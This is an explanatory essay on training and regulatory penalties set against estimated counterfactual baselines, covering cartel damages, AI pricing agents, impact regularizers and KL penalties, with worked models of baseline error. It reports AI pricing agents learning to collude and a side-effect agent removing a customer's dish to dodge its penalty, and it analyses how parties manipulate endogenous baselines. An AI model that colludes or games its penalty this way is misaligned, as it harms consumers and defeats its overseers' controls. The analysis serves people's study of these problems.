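# Training penalties set against an estimated counterfactual baseline, and what happens when the baseline is wrong

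## What a penalty against an estimated baseline is

A baseline penalty is a penalty for departing from what would have happened otherwise. Regulators impose such penalties on firms, and engineers build them into the training of AI systems. Suppose a regulator fines a shop's pricing program for every cent it charges above the competitive price, the price that would hold if the shop and its rivals were really competing. The actual price is on record, but the regulator has to estimate the competitive price because that competition did not take place. If the actual price is 1.60 and the estimate is 1.47, the fine covers 13 cents on every unit sold. If the estimate is 1.55, it covers 5 cents.

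In August 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, which makes rent-setting software, alleging that the software had helped landlords coordinate rent increases across millions of apartments. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) starts from this case. Measuring the harm would require knowing the rents tenants would have paid without the software, which no lease records.

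Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, implemented the fine in a simulated market. Two language-model agents set prices against each other, and each one's payoff for a round was its profit minus a penalty, calculated as a detection probability times a running total of its overcharges. Only prices above the competitive level added to the total. The agents saw only the profit left after the penalty, not the rule behind it. Garra could compute the competitive price from the simulated market's demand and cost equations, which a regulator of real shops doesn't have.

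### The general form

Penalties of this kind share one form:

reward used in training = R − λ · d(x, b̂)

R is what the party earns before any penalty, which is profit for a firm and task reward for a trained agent. The actual outcome is x, and b̂ is the penalty's estimate of what would have happened otherwise. The true baseline is b, without the hat. The deviation measure d measures the gap between x and b̂, and λ (lambda) sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of deviation. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) writes penalties on an agent's side effects this way, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a formula of the same form for training chatbots. In Garra's fine, x is the price, b̂ is the computed competitive price, and d is the excess of the price over b̂ times the quantity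 sold, added up over rounds with older amounts given less weight. The detection probability takes the place of λ, but it is not constant, because it rises when prices stay high.

When λ is finite, a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with an agent that has to make an omelette. A ban on irreversible acts would stop the agent from breaking eggs, however large the reward for the omelette. Under a penalty, the agent still breaks the eggs, because the reward for the omelette is larger than the penalty, but it doesn't break a vase to take a shortcut that gains it only a little.

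Writing the formula requires three choices that it does not show. The first is the counterfactual. The price "without collusion" could mean the price that these two shops would charge as rivals, or the price in a market that a third shop had entered. The second is the estimator, the procedure that computes b̂ from the available data. The third is the deviation measure. Garra's is one-sided, so a price below the baseline earns no refund. Krakovna and colleagues tried a measure that depends only on how hard it is to return to the baseline state, and it gave the same maximum penalty for one broken vase as for a hundred.

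### Reward, policy and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning methods train a program by trial and error. The program, or agent, observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. In Lambert's introductory example, a thermostat can switch a heater on or off and receives a reward of 1 when the room is within 2 degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater on and off at random. Over many episodes, its policy shifts toward heating when the room is cold, because doing so brought more reward.

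Training maximises the return, which is the sum of future rewards, with later ones counting for less. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calculates that at a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. An agent that maximises return will accept a penalty now for a large enough gain later. If the baseline depends on past behaviour, that gain can be a more lenient baseline.

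In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues trained pricing agents with Q-learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table in which each cell holds an estimate of the return from taking a particular action in a particular state. After each round, the program moves one cell's estimate part of the way toward the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Each of the two firms' programs chose among 15 prices and stored both firms' prices from the previous round, so its table had 3,375 cells. The programs settled on prices well above the competitive level, although nobody had instructed them to collude or given them a model of the market.

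Language models fit the same scheme. The state is the prompt, the action is the whole response, and in the training Lambert describes, the reward comes from a second model that has learned which responses people prefer. Garra's pricing agents fit less closely because their market involved no training. Before each decision, the language model read the history of prices and profits and its own notes, and adjusted its price based on these.

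### The Nash price and the monopoly price

In these simulated markets "competitive price" has an exact meaning. It is the Nash price, the price at which no firm gains by changing its own price in a single round of competition. The monopoly price is the one that maximises the firms' joint profit, as if a single owner controlled them all. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) calls the demand model that Calvano and colleagues used the standard benchmark environment for research on algorithmic collusion. In its two-firm version the products are similar but not identical, each unit costs 1 to make, and a customer may also buy nothing. Firm 1's share of the customers is

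s₁ = exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

where 2 stands for the quality of the product, 0.25 for how different the two products are in customers' eyes, and the final 1 for the option of not buying.

Garra derives both prices. A firm that takes its rival's price as given maximizes its profit where p = 1 + 0.25/(1 − s), and when both firms do this, the price is about 1.473. A single owner of both products doesn't lose a customer who switches from one to the other, so the condition becomes p = 1 + 0.25/(1 − 2s) and the price is about 1.925.

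When both firms charge 1.473, each sells to about 47 of every 100 customers and earns 22.3. When both charge 1.925, each sells to about 36 and earns 33.7. The higher price is unstable in a single round because a firm whose rival charges 1.925 earns the most by dropping its own price to about 1.66, which raises its profit to roughly 41. To keep the price at 1.925, firms need a reason not to undercut each other, such as the fear of a price war in later rounds.

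The collusion index measures where a market falls between the two benchmarks, with 0 for Nash and 1 for monopoly. Calvano and colleagues compute it from profits and Garra from prices, and the results can differ a good deal. If both firms charge 1.60, the price index is 0.28 and the profit index is 0.43. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) uses the profit version and notes that a score under zero can have opposite causes. Firms may be charging less than the Nash price, or they may be charging so much more than a monopolist would that they lose most of their customers.

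### Three families of baseline

In antitrust, the baseline is the but-for price, which customers would have paid had there been no collusion. It is estimated from market records, namely prices from before or after the suspected collusion, prices in comparable markets, and costs. Simulation studies instead use the Nash price, computed from known demand and cost. Computing it can be hard even with full knowledge of the market. Sivachandran and Paleja point out that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard in general, which means that nobody knows an efficient method for every game. Their penalty avoids this problem by penalizing an agent for behaving differently after a rival defects than after the rival cooperates. It targets the retaliation that sustains collusive prices and doesn't require a competitive price, though it does require a rule for deciding when a rival has defected.

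For an agent that acts on its surroundings, such as a household robot, the baseline is a state of the world. The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would follow if the agent had done nothing at the latest step only. Estimating either requires a simulator or a model learned from observations of the environment, which can be run forward with the agent idle. Krakovna and colleagues worked in small grid worlds, where the simulator is exact. They also tried using the state at the moment of deployment as the baseline. This needs no model, but they found that it penalises changes the agent did not cause. To avoid such a penalty in a simulated sushi restaurant, the agent took a dish off the conveyor belt before a hungry customer could eat it.

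For language models, the baseline is the behaviour of a reference policy, which is fixed or changes slowly and is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning began. The penalty is for drifting from this policy. Lambert reports that most implementations as of 2026 measure the drift by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is large when the trained model favours responses to which the reference policy gives little probability. The reference policy's probabilities can be computed directly, although trainers usually estimate the divergence from sampled responses. The larger estimate is the use of the reference policy as a stand-in for how a well-behaved model would answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes the policy as encoding fluency, instruction-following and a prior over reasonable responses. The data behind it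 include the examples used to teach the model to follow instructions. By Lambert's figures, these numbered about 10,000, mostly human-written, for OpenAI's InstructGPT, and about a million, mostly synthetic, for the open model Tülu 3.

### The other baseline in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning textbooks also use "baseline" in another sense. Policy-gradient methods train a policy by running it and then raising the probability of each action in proportion to the return that followed. Returns depend partly on luck, which makes the updates noisy. To reduce the noise, programmers subtract from each return a baseline b(s), often an estimate of the average return from state s, and reinforce the action according to the difference. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that this affects only the variance of the updates, provided the baseline does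 not depend on the action.

The proof, which *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines* (2017) sets out, is short. For a policy π, the average contribution of the subtracted term in a given state is

b(s) · Σₐ π(a|s) ∇ log π(a|s) = b(s) · ∇ Σₐ π(a|s) = b(s) · ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1. A baseline of 0, 20 or a million produces the same update on average, and the best policy stays the best policy. If b varies with the action, it no longer comes out of the sum, and the updates can acquire a bias.

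The baseline in a penalty is part of the objective, so it helps determine which policy is best. A program penalized for every cent above 1.47 will generally have a different best price from one penalized for every cent above 1.55. An exception is when d is simply x − b̂, which rewards each cent below the baseline as much as it penalizes each cent above it. Then b̂ only adds a constant to the reward, and its level doesn't affect which policy is best, as long as the party cannot influence it. The level can change the best policy when the penalty is one-sided or applies to distance in either direction.

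The two meanings of "baseline" are easiest to confuse in *Look Back* (2026). Kim, Abbasov and colleagues use a model to rewrite a recorded episode as it would have gone if the agent had acted differently but had the same luck. They then subtract the predicted return of the rewritten episodes from the actual return. This baseline is an estimated counterfactual, but it is used to separate the effect of an action from chance and doesn't change the agent's goal. Kim and colleagues prove that it leaves the average update unbiased under certain conditions.

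### Three ways for the baseline to be wrong

The designer may have picked the wrong counterfactual. Garra's study includes a treatment in which a third seller joins the market and sets prices at random around 1.473. This lowers the Nash price for the two original firms to 1.389 and their monopoly price to 1.563. A price of 1.60, which scores 0.28 on the two-firm scale, scores 1.22 on the new one, above the monopoly level. A regulator who kept using the two-firm benchmark would see only mild overpricing, and more data about two-firm competition would not correct the error. Lindner and colleagues give an example from control, in which an agent drives a car on a highway. Doing nothing probably ends in a crash, so a penalty for departing from inaction would penalize the agent for steering.

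An estimate can also be inaccurate when it targets the right counterfactual. Suppose a regulator knows the demand and knows that two firms would have competed, but estimates the unit cost at 1.05 instead of 1.00. The regulator then computes a Nash price of 1.518 instead of 1.473, so the fine leaves out 4.5 cents of overcharge on every unit. Better cost records would reduce this error, but they wouldn't help a regulator who had overlooked a third seller.

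Finally, the estimate may depend on the behaviour of the penalised party, which makes the baseline endogenous. If the regulator uses last year's price as the baseline, the shop has a reason to raise its price the year before. This can happen without intent, and even when the estimate is accurate. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt faces little penalty at that step, since the vase is still whole. When the vase reaches the end of the belt and breaks, the baseline already includes the broken vase, because by then it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues fix this by running the actual state and the baseline state forward with the agent idle and comparing the two futures, so that the agent is penalised when it puts the vase on the belt.

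## How an error in the baseline changes what the penalised party does

A small model is enough to work out what each kind of error does to behaviour. A party chooses a number x, such as a price or a quantity of pollution. With no penalty it would choose x₀, and moving away from x₀ costs it (k/2)(x − x₀)², where k sets how fast that cost rises. The penalty for departing from the estimated baseline is (λ/2)(x − b̂)². The party therefore maximises

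−(k/2)(x − x₀)² − (λ/2)(x − b̂)²

The squares are an approximation, but almost any smooth profit curve looks like a parabola near its peak. Ordinary fines can also produce squared penalties. If the fine and the chance of getting caught are both proportional to the overcharge, the average fine grows with the square of the overcharge.

At the best x, a small further move toward b̂ costs the party exactly as much as it saves in penalty, so k(x₀ − x) = λ(x − b̂). Solving for x gives

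x* = (k·x₀ + λ·b̂)/(k + λ)

This is a weighted average of what the party would do without the penalty and the estimated baseline. With k = 1, λ = 3 and x₀ = 10, a correct estimate of 4 leads the party to choose (10 + 12)/4 = 5.5. It stops short of 4 because moving any closer would reduce the penalty by less than the party would lose by moving.

### A biased estimate

Suppose the true baseline is still 4 but the estimate is 6. The party now chooses (10 + 18)/4 = 7. A share λ/(k + λ) of any bias in the estimate passes into behaviour. Here that share is three quarters, so a bias of 2 moves behaviour by 1.5.

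Rewriting the penalty shows why. If e is the error, b̂ − b, then

−(λ/2)(x − b̂)² = −(λ/2)(x − b)² + λ·e·(x − b) − (λ/2)·e²

The first term on the right is the penalty the designer meant to impose, and the last is a constant. The middle term is a bonus of λ·e, or 6 in the example, for every unit by which the party exceeds the true baseline. An error in a language model's reference policy likewise acts as a spurious reward for responses to which that policy assigns too much probability.

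Since the bonus is proportional to λ, a stronger penalty transmits more of the bias. The share transmitted is one half at λ = 1, three quarters at λ = 3 and nine tenths at λ = 9. If the party is at 7 and the regulator triples λ from 3 to 9, the party moves to 6.4. That is closer to 4, but no increase in λ will move the party below 6.

The effect of an estimate that is too low depends on the strength of the penalty, λ. At λ = 3, an estimate of 2 brings the party to exactly 4, the true baseline, because the error makes up for the weakness of the penalty. At λ = 9, the same estimate brings it to 2.8, well below the true baseline. A shop in that position would charge less than it would under competition, and a robot might leave useful work undone.

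### When a lower baseline leads to a higher price

In this model the party always moves in the same direction as the estimate. Antitrust damages can have the opposite effect, as Harrington (2005) showed in *Optimal Cartel Pricing in the Presence of an Antitrust Authority*. He models a cartel that may get caught in any period and then pays damages equal to a multiple of the overcharge times the number of units sold. A higher multiple or chance of detection reduces the cartel's long-run price, but using a lower but-for price to calculate damages increases it.

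The cartel can reduce its damages in two ways. It can cut the overcharge by lowering its price, or sell fewer units by raising its price. A lower but-for price increases the damages on each unit, which makes selling fewer units more worthwhile.

A calculation with the demand curve from Harrington's simulations shows the size of the effect. Customers buy 1,000 − P units at price P, production is free, and each dollar of damages costs the cartel 20 cents on average, after allowing for the chance that nobody catches it. The cartel then maximises

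P(1,000 − P) − 0.2(P − b̂)(1,000 − P)

The cartel charges 475 when the but-for price is 200 and 487.50 when it is 100. If the court instead counted the units that customers would have bought at the but-for price, the cartel could no longer reduce its damages by selling less. It would then charge 420 when the but-for price is 200 and 410 when it is 100, so a lower but-for price would lead to a lower cartel price, as it usually does.

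Harrington notes that the reversal can also disappear if the chance of detection rises steeply with the price. The result still matters for any fine that multiplies an overcharge by actual sales, including the one in Garra's simulated market. A regulator who sets the baseline low as a precaution may raise the price.

### Random error under a squared penalty

An estimate can be right on average and still miss in each case. Let b̂ equal b plus an error with an average of zero and variance σ², and suppose the party has to choose x before it learns the estimate. The average penalty is

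(λ/2)(x − b)² + (λ/2)σ²

The second term doesn't contain x, so the party still chooses 5.5. A typical error of 2 (σ² = 4) raises its average penalty by 6.

That extra cost can decide whether the party takes part. In the example, the penalty and the cost of moving away from x₀ add up to 13.5 when the estimate is exact and 19.5 when it is noisy. A firm that would earn 16 with no penalty keeps 2.5 in the first case and loses 3.5 in the second. In the second case it does better to close or move to another market, even though no one claims its conduct is worse. A program in training usually can't leave, so the constant doesn't have this effect on it.

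The legal scholars Baker and Raskolnikov make the same point about vague laws in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*. When uncertainty increases, a firm gains very little by slightly adjusting its behaviour, because its original choice was already its best, but the higher chance of the regulator's disapproval directly reduces its payoff. They use this to explain why large corporations lobby for clear rules and will even accept less favourable ones to get them. Their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017), adds that greater legal or factual uncertainty harms firms when larger deviations are more likely to lead to enforcement, which is the situation that produces a squared penalty.

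The result that noise doesn't change behaviour depends on two assumptions. One is that the party doesn't know the estimate in advance. If it does, it responds to each error as it would to a bias, choosing 7 when the estimate is 6 and 4 when the estimate is 2. The average choice is still 5.5, but individual parties' choices vary around it. Because the parties can adapt, they lose only 1.5 on average from the noise instead of 6.

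The other assumption is that the size of the errors doesn't depend on x, but a model learned from data is often less accurate for conduct that is rare in the data. If σ² rises by 1 for each unit of x, each extra unit adds a further λ/2 to the party's expected penalty, and the party chooses about 5.13 instead of 5.5. It moves toward conduct that is estimated more precisely, whether or not that conduct is better.

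### Random error under a one-sided penalty

Many fines apply only above the baseline. If the penalty is λ for every unit of x above b̂, and nothing below it, then one more unit of x costs the party λ when b̂ turns out to lie below x and nothing otherwise. On average the charge for that unit is

λ · F(x)

where F(x) is the probability that b̂ lies below x. When the errors are symmetric, a party exactly at the true baseline has an even chance of being above the estimate. It faces a charge of about λ/2, half of what the designer intended.

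In the running example, the party at x = 4 would gain 6 from another unit of x. With an exact baseline, a charge of λ = 6 is enough to hold it there. If the estimate is instead equally likely to fall anywhere between 2 and 6, the party moves up to 5.2, even though the estimate is right on average. Doubling λ to 12 brings it back to 4.

Calfee and Craswell (1985) derive this result for the law in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*. One of their examples is a railroad whose engines throw sparks that can set fire to neighbouring fields. The railroad must decide how much to spend preventing sparks before it knows how much risk a court will consider reasonable. If the court charges it only for the harm above the permitted level, an uncertain standard leads the railroad to take too much risk. The remedy is to multiply the damages by 1/F, with F measured at the socially best level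 of risk.

The right multiplier λ depends on the errors in the baseline estimate. If the baseline is exact, too strong a penalty does no harm, since the party stays at 4 whether λ is 6 or 18. With the noisy estimate, λ = 18 pushes the party down to about 3.45. If the estimate is also biased, falling between 4 and 8, F is zero at the true baseline and no finite multiplier will keep the party there.

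Noise in the estimate also changes how much a bias affects the party's behaviour. With a noise-free estimate and λ = 12, the party matches the estimate, so its behaviour shifts by the full amount of any moderate bias. When the estimate varies by 2 in either direction, moving its average from 4 to 6 moves the party from 4 to 5.5, which is three quarters of the shift. Calfee and Craswell prove that under this rule the party's share of the shift always lies between 0 and 1. A regulator can therefore correct for noise by shifting the standard instead of raising the damages, but needs to know how far to shift it.

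The penalties discussed so far start from zero at the baseline, but many legal penalties jump there. Under the rule that Calfee and Craswell call full damages, a railroad that slightly exceeds the standard pays for all the harm it caused, including the part that a lawful level of risk would have caused. Being a little more careful then reduces the damages and also raises the chance that the railroad owes nothing. The second benefit can lead it to be more careful than it should be, even when courts are equally likely to err in either direction.

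The running example shows both outcomes if λ stays at 6, the estimate stays between 2 and 6, and there is also a fixed fine for exceeding the estimate by any amount. A fixed fine of 12 exactly offsets the effect of the noise, and the party returns to 4. A fixed fine of 24 brings it down to 2.8. Calfee and Craswell conclude that the usual advice to multiply penalties by one over the chance of punishment is wrong for penalties that jump. For those penalties, the right multiplier is smaller and can be below one.

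They also show that uncertainty stops mattering if the court pays defendants who stay below the standard, because the estimate then only adds a constant, as it does when the deviation measure is x − b̂. The drawback they name is that even defendants who obeyed the law would have to come to court. Another drawback is that the regulator has to get λ exactly right.

### A baseline that depends on the party's conduct

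The errors so far came from outside. With an endogenous baseline, the party helps to produce them. Suppose the estimate is a mixture of the true baseline and the party's own conduct:

b̂ = (1 − α)b + αx

where α is the weight on the party's conduct. The gap that the penalty measures is x − b̂ = (1 − α)(x − b), so the penalty becomes

(λ/2)(1 − α)²(x − b)²

The party behaves as if the baseline were correct and the strength of the penalty had fallen from λ to λ(1 − α)². With α = 0.5, the strength falls from 3 to 0.75, and the party chooses (10 + 0.75 · 4)/1.75, or about 7.43. The estimated baseline rises to 5.71. A regulator who compares the party's choice with this estimate sees an excess of 1.71, when the real excess is 3.43.

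Part of this rise happens even if the party takes each estimate as given and ignores its influence on the next one. Its conduct and the estimate still push each other up until the party settles at 6.4 and the estimate at 5.2. The effective strength is then λ(1 − α), which is 1.5. The rest of the rise, from 6.4 to 7.43, occurs only when the party takes its influence into account. An upward drift in the baseline therefore does not prove that anyone has manipulated it. The formula λ(1 − α) also covers a price penalty based on the market average, since each firm's own price is part of that average.

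In antitrust cases, firms can influence the baseline after the conduct that the court is judging. American courts often estimate this baseline, the but-for price, from prices before and after the cartel. Harrington (2004), in *Post-Cartel Pricing During Litigation*, models firms that have been caught but don't yet know what they owe. If they keep their prices high, they lose some current profit but raise the estimated but-for price, which reduces the calculated overcharge on every unit they sold during the cartel.

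In one set of Harrington's simulations, with fairly similar products, the price after the cartel is 45% above the competitive price with two firms, 15% with four and 4% with eight. An estimate of the competitive price that gives half its weight to these later prices would be too high by half those percentages. The effect shrinks with more firms because each firm's price then has less weight in the average and each firm owes damages on fewer units.

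The market for graphite electrodes, which steelmakers use in electric furnaces, fits the prediction. Producers ran a cartel from 1992 to 1997 and raised the price from $1.00 a pound to a peak of $1.56. Two years after the cartel ended, the price was still more than 20% above its pre-cartel level, and Harrington found that input costs couldn't explain the difference. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the firms may have kept coordinating without meeting. A proper test would need the dates of their settlements with customers, most of which are not public.

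### When today's conduct sets tomorrow's baseline

Often the baseline depends on what the party did last time. Let b̂ in each round be (1 − α)b plus α times the party's x from the round before. An extra unit of x now costs λ(x − b̂) in penalty, but it also raises the next round's baseline by α, which saves αλ(x − b̂) then. If the party values the next round at δ times the present one, its conduct settles where the effective strength of the penalty is

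λ(1 − α)(1 − αδ)

With α = 0.5, a party that ignores the future (δ = 0) settles at 6.4, one with δ = 0.9 at about 7.29, and a perfectly patient one at 7.43. Patience makes the problem worse because the benefit comes later than the loss.

If the baseline is the last round's conduct, so that α = 1, the effective strength is zero. Even a party that ignores the future then returns to x₀ in small steps, so the penalty delays the return but does not prevent it. With x₀ = 10 and a starting baseline of 4, the party chooses 5.5, then 6.63, then 7.47, and after ten rounds it is at 9.66.

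Harrington's 2005 model of a cartel has the same mechanism. Customers become suspicious when prices change quickly, not when they are high, so last period's price serves as the baseline. The cartel responds by raising its price gradually. If the only penalty is a fixed fine, and the fine does not deter the cartel from forming, the price eventually reaches the monopoly level. Damages that grow with the price keep it below that level.

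When good results raise the next target, there is an incentive to hold back. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) analyses this incentive. However, *The Ratchet Effect* (Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2022) reports surveys in which managers' targets rose after good years without the predicted harm to incentives.

### Who joins when joining is voluntary

When parties can choose whether to join a scheme, errors that average zero across all parties can still be biased among those who join. Suppose many identical parties have a true baseline of 4, and equal numbers of them are given estimates of 2, 4 and 6. Joining costs them 24, 13.5 and 6 respectively. If each party gets a benefit of 10 for joining, only those with an estimate of 6 will join. Every baseline in the scheme is then too high by 2, and every member chooses 7.

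Medicare, the US public health insurer for older and disabled people, ran into this problem with hip and knee replacements. In 2016 it began setting hospitals in 67 randomly chosen metropolitan areas a target price for each patient, covering the operation and the following 90 days. If the bills were below the target, the hospital kept the difference, and if they were above it, the hospital was supposed to pay the difference, with limits on both amounts. The target was an estimate of what the care would have cost under the old system, minus a small discount. After about two years, Medicare made the scheme voluntary in half of these areas.

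Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary Regulation*, used this change to study who stays. In their model, a hospital joins if

(target price − its usual cost) + ½ · (the cost reduction it would make) > 0

Usual cost means what Medicare would have paid for the hospital's patients under the old system. The first term is the error in the hospital's favour, which the hospital receives without changing anything. The second term is the hospital's gain from becoming more efficient. It includes a factor of one half because the effort of saving uses up half of the savings.

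Of the 279 hospitals that could choose whether to stay in the scheme, 73 stayed. Before the scheme began, the bills for their patients had been about $1,600 lower per patient than at the hospitals that left. They had also cut costs slightly more while the scheme was compulsory, by $791 against $665, but that difference could easily be chance. In the model, the gap between a hospital's target price and its usual costs affected the choice more than the savings it could make. Usual costs varied between hospitals with a standard deviation of about $5,000, and the target prices captured only part of that variation. The average cost reduction was only about $250 in the model, and about $800 in a direct comparison of metropolitan areas.

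Einav and colleagues estimate that the scheme was modestly better for society than the old system, even though joining was voluntary. But much of the money went to hospitals because their targets were generous.

Medicare's formula also involved a trade-off between two kinds of error. Medicare at first based two thirds of the target on the hospital's own past costs and one third on its region's, and planned to move to regional costs alone. That change makes the baseline less endogenous, because a hospital has little influence over its region's average. But it also makes the baseline less accurate for hospitals that differ from their neighbours, which gives those with low costs more reason to join and those with high costs more reason to leave.

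The table lists the failure the model predicts for each type of error. The true baseline is 4 throughout, and the party would choose 10 with no penalty.

| Error in the baseline | What the party does | Predicted failure |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate too high (6) | Chooses 7 instead of 5.5 | Tolerated harm |
| Estimate too low (2) with a strong penalty (λ = 9) | Chooses 2.8 | Overcorrection |
| Random error, squared penalty | Still chooses 5.5 but pays 6 more on average | Exit |
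| Random error, one-sided penalty (λ = 6) | Chooses 5.2 instead of 4 | Tolerated harm |
| Random error, one-sided penalty (λ = 6) plus a fixed fine of 24 | Chooses 2.8 instead of 4 | Overcorrection |
| Estimate gives half its weight to the party's current conduct | Chooses 7.43 instead of 5.5 | Manipulation |
| Estimate equals the party's last choice | Returns to 10 step by step | Manipulation, or tolerated harm if there is no intent |
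| Estimates vary and joining is voluntary | Joins only if its estimate is too high | Tolerated harm among those who join, exit of the rest |

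## Estimating the competitive price in cartel cases

In a cartel damages case, economists have to estimate the but-for price, and the two sides' economists often disagree about it.

The simplest estimate is the average price outside the cartel period. Harrington describes a case in which buyers of steam turbine generators sued General Electric. Discounts off the list price averaged 11% during the conspiracy and 25.33% after it. On a list price of $100, the buyers paid $89 and claimed they would otherwise have paid $74.67. This method counts the whole difference as the cartel's effect, even if costs or demand also changed.

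Harrington also quotes a 2009 study that the consultancy Oxera wrote for the European Commission as a step toward guidance for courts. The study lists three ways to use data from outside the cartel: comparing periods, comparing markets, and combining the two.

### Regression on prices before and after the cartel

To separate the cartel's effect from other influences, economists usually fit an equation such as

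P(t) = a + c · X(t) + g · C(t) + error(t)

The economist models the price in month t as P(t) = a + c · X(t) + g · C(t), where X(t) stands for costs and demand conditions, and C(t) is a dummy variable that equals 1 in months when the cartel was active and 0 in all others. The economist picks the values of a, c and g that fit the recorded prices most closely. The estimated overcharge is then g, and the but-for price is a + c · X(t). Suppose a = 0.40, c = 1.2 and g = 0.30, and X contains only the cost of a raw material, which is 50 cents per unit. The but-for price is $1.00, and the price with the cartel is $1.30.

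The result depends on which variables the economist includes in X. Harrington cites a case against chicken producers in which the buyers' experts included the prices of beef, pork and turkey, the season, consumers' income and chicken production per person. Including production is risky because a cartel raises prices by restricting output, so holding output constant can make part of the overcharge look like the effect of scarcity.

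The dummy method assumes that the cartel added the same amount to the price every month and that costs and demand affected prices in the same way with and without the cartel. Clark and Houde (2014) studied four gasoline cartels in Quebec whose margins were 20% higher than those in the rest of the province. The cartels' prices also responded differently to rising and falling costs, which a single constant g cannot capture.

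The forecasting method does not require the overcharge to be constant. The economist fits the equation without C(t), using only months without collusion, and then inserts the costs and demand conditions of the cartel months to predict the competitive price. This requires enough months without collusion, and the relationship between costs and prices in those months has to hold during the cartel too. Nieberding (2006), in *Estimating Overcharges in Antitrust Cases Using a Reduced-Form Approach*, warns that an equation can fit the months without collusion well and still forecast badly. He also notes that the two methods give the same answer if the dummy method has a separate dummy for every cartel month, because the cartel months then no longer affect a and c.

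### Comparison markets

An economist can also look at a market where nobody was colluding. Gilbert, in *Testing for Price-Fixing Effects*, gives an example in which the average price in the suspect market rises from $1.50 before the alleged collusion to $2.00 during it. In a comparable market it rises from $1.60 to $1.70. Comparing the two periods in the suspect market gives an overcharge of 50 cents. Comparing the two markets during the collusion gives 30 cents. The difference-in-differences method subtracts one market's change from the other's:

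(2.00 − 1.50) − (1.70 − 1.60) = 0.40

The estimate of 50 cents is right if nothing except collusion changed between the periods. The estimate of 30 cents is right if both markets would have had the same price without collusion. The estimate of 40 cents is right if prices in the two markets would have risen by the same amount without collusion, even if the prices themselves differed.

Gilbert then asks whether the 40 cents could be due to chance. He supposes 24 monthly prices for each market and period, with a standard deviation of $1, and calculates a standard error of 10 cents. But that is the standard error of a single average of all 96 prices. The standard error is about 41 cents for a comparison of four averages, each of 24 independent prices, so a difference of 40 cents could easily be due to chance.

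Erutku and Hildebrand used difference-in-differences to study a gasoline cartel in Sherbrooke, Quebec, with Montreal as the comparison. Harrington reports that they found Sherbrooke's price fell by 1.75 cents a litre relative to Montreal's after Canada's Competition Bureau announced its investigation. For international cartels, such as those in vitamins and lysine (an animal feed additive), there is usually no comparable market outside the cartel.

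### Cost-plus estimates and simulated competition

A cost-plus estimate adds a normal profit margin to the cost of production, but it is hard to know what margin is normal. Boyer and Kotchoni (2015), in *How Much Do Cartel Overcharge?*, warn against counting the whole margin as overcharge, because firms with few rivals can earn substantial margins without colluding. In Calvano and colleagues' simulated market, a unit costs 1 to make and the Nash price is 1.473. If the firms charge 1.60, the overcharge is 8.6% of the Nash price. An analyst who took cost as the price without collusion would report 60%.

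Instead of assuming a normal margin, the economist can simulate competition by estimating how customers respond to prices and combining this with the firms' costs to compute the Nash price. This method needs no clean period or comparison market, but it does need the right model of demand and of how the firms compete. Suppose that, in the same market, the economist sets the parameter for how different the two products are at 0.30 instead of 0.25. The computed Nash price rises from 1.473 to 1.546, so if the firms charge 1.60, the estimated overcharge falls from 12.7 cents to 5.4 cents.

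The Nash price may not always be the right target. Firms in some industries keep prices above it through tacit collusion, in which each firm, without any agreement, keeps its price high because it expects the others to do the same. If a cartel's members would have done this anyway, the but-for price, meaning the price without the illegal agreement, is higher than the Nash price. Harrington notes that economists don't agree on what the but-for price should be in such an industry.

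### Clean periods that are not clean

All methods that compare periods need prices that the cartel did not affect. The start of a cartel is harder to date than its end. A memo about a meeting shows that the firms were colluding that year, but if a year has no memos, someone may have destroyed them. Economists therefore tend to count some cartel months as clean. Suppose the competitive price is $1.00, the cartel price is $1.30, and six of the 24 "clean" months belong to the cartel. Their average price is $1.075, so the estimated overcharge is 22.5 cents instead of 30.

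Prices from before the cartel may also be too old to be of much use. In a sample of 184 discovered cartels that Harrington cites, cartels lasted a little over seven years on average, and 22% lasted more than ten.

Sometimes the price before the cartel is unusually low. In the 18 months before the citric acid cartel formed, the price fell from about 80 cents a pound to 60. Eighteen months after the cartel formed, it was back at 80 cents. The overcharge is 20 cents if the benchmark is 60 cents, and zero if it is the earlier price. Harrington suggests that such a fall can come from a temporary struggle, for example when demand has shrunk and each firm is waiting for another to leave the market. In that case, the price would have risen again without a cartel, so using the low price as the benchmark overstates the damage.

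An economist who treats prices from a price war after the cartel as normal will also overestimate the overcharge, because those prices are below the competitive level. *How to deal with price wars in cartel damages estimations?* (E.CA Economics, 2012) describes one case, the German cement cartel, which lasted from 1997 to 2001.

If firms keep colluding tacitly after a cartel ends, using post-cartel prices as the competitive benchmark makes the estimated overcharge too low. Experts on the lysine cartel disagreed over whether this had happened. White suggested using prices from the last six months of 1995, after a well-publicised FBI raid in June, to estimate what the producers would have charged without conspiring. Connor attributed the prices after the raid to collusion that had continued in some form. Chowdhury and Crede (2020) note in *Post-Cartel Tacit Collusion* that lysine prices rose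 after the cartel was detected. If Connor was right, White's benchmark is too high and hides part of the overcharge.

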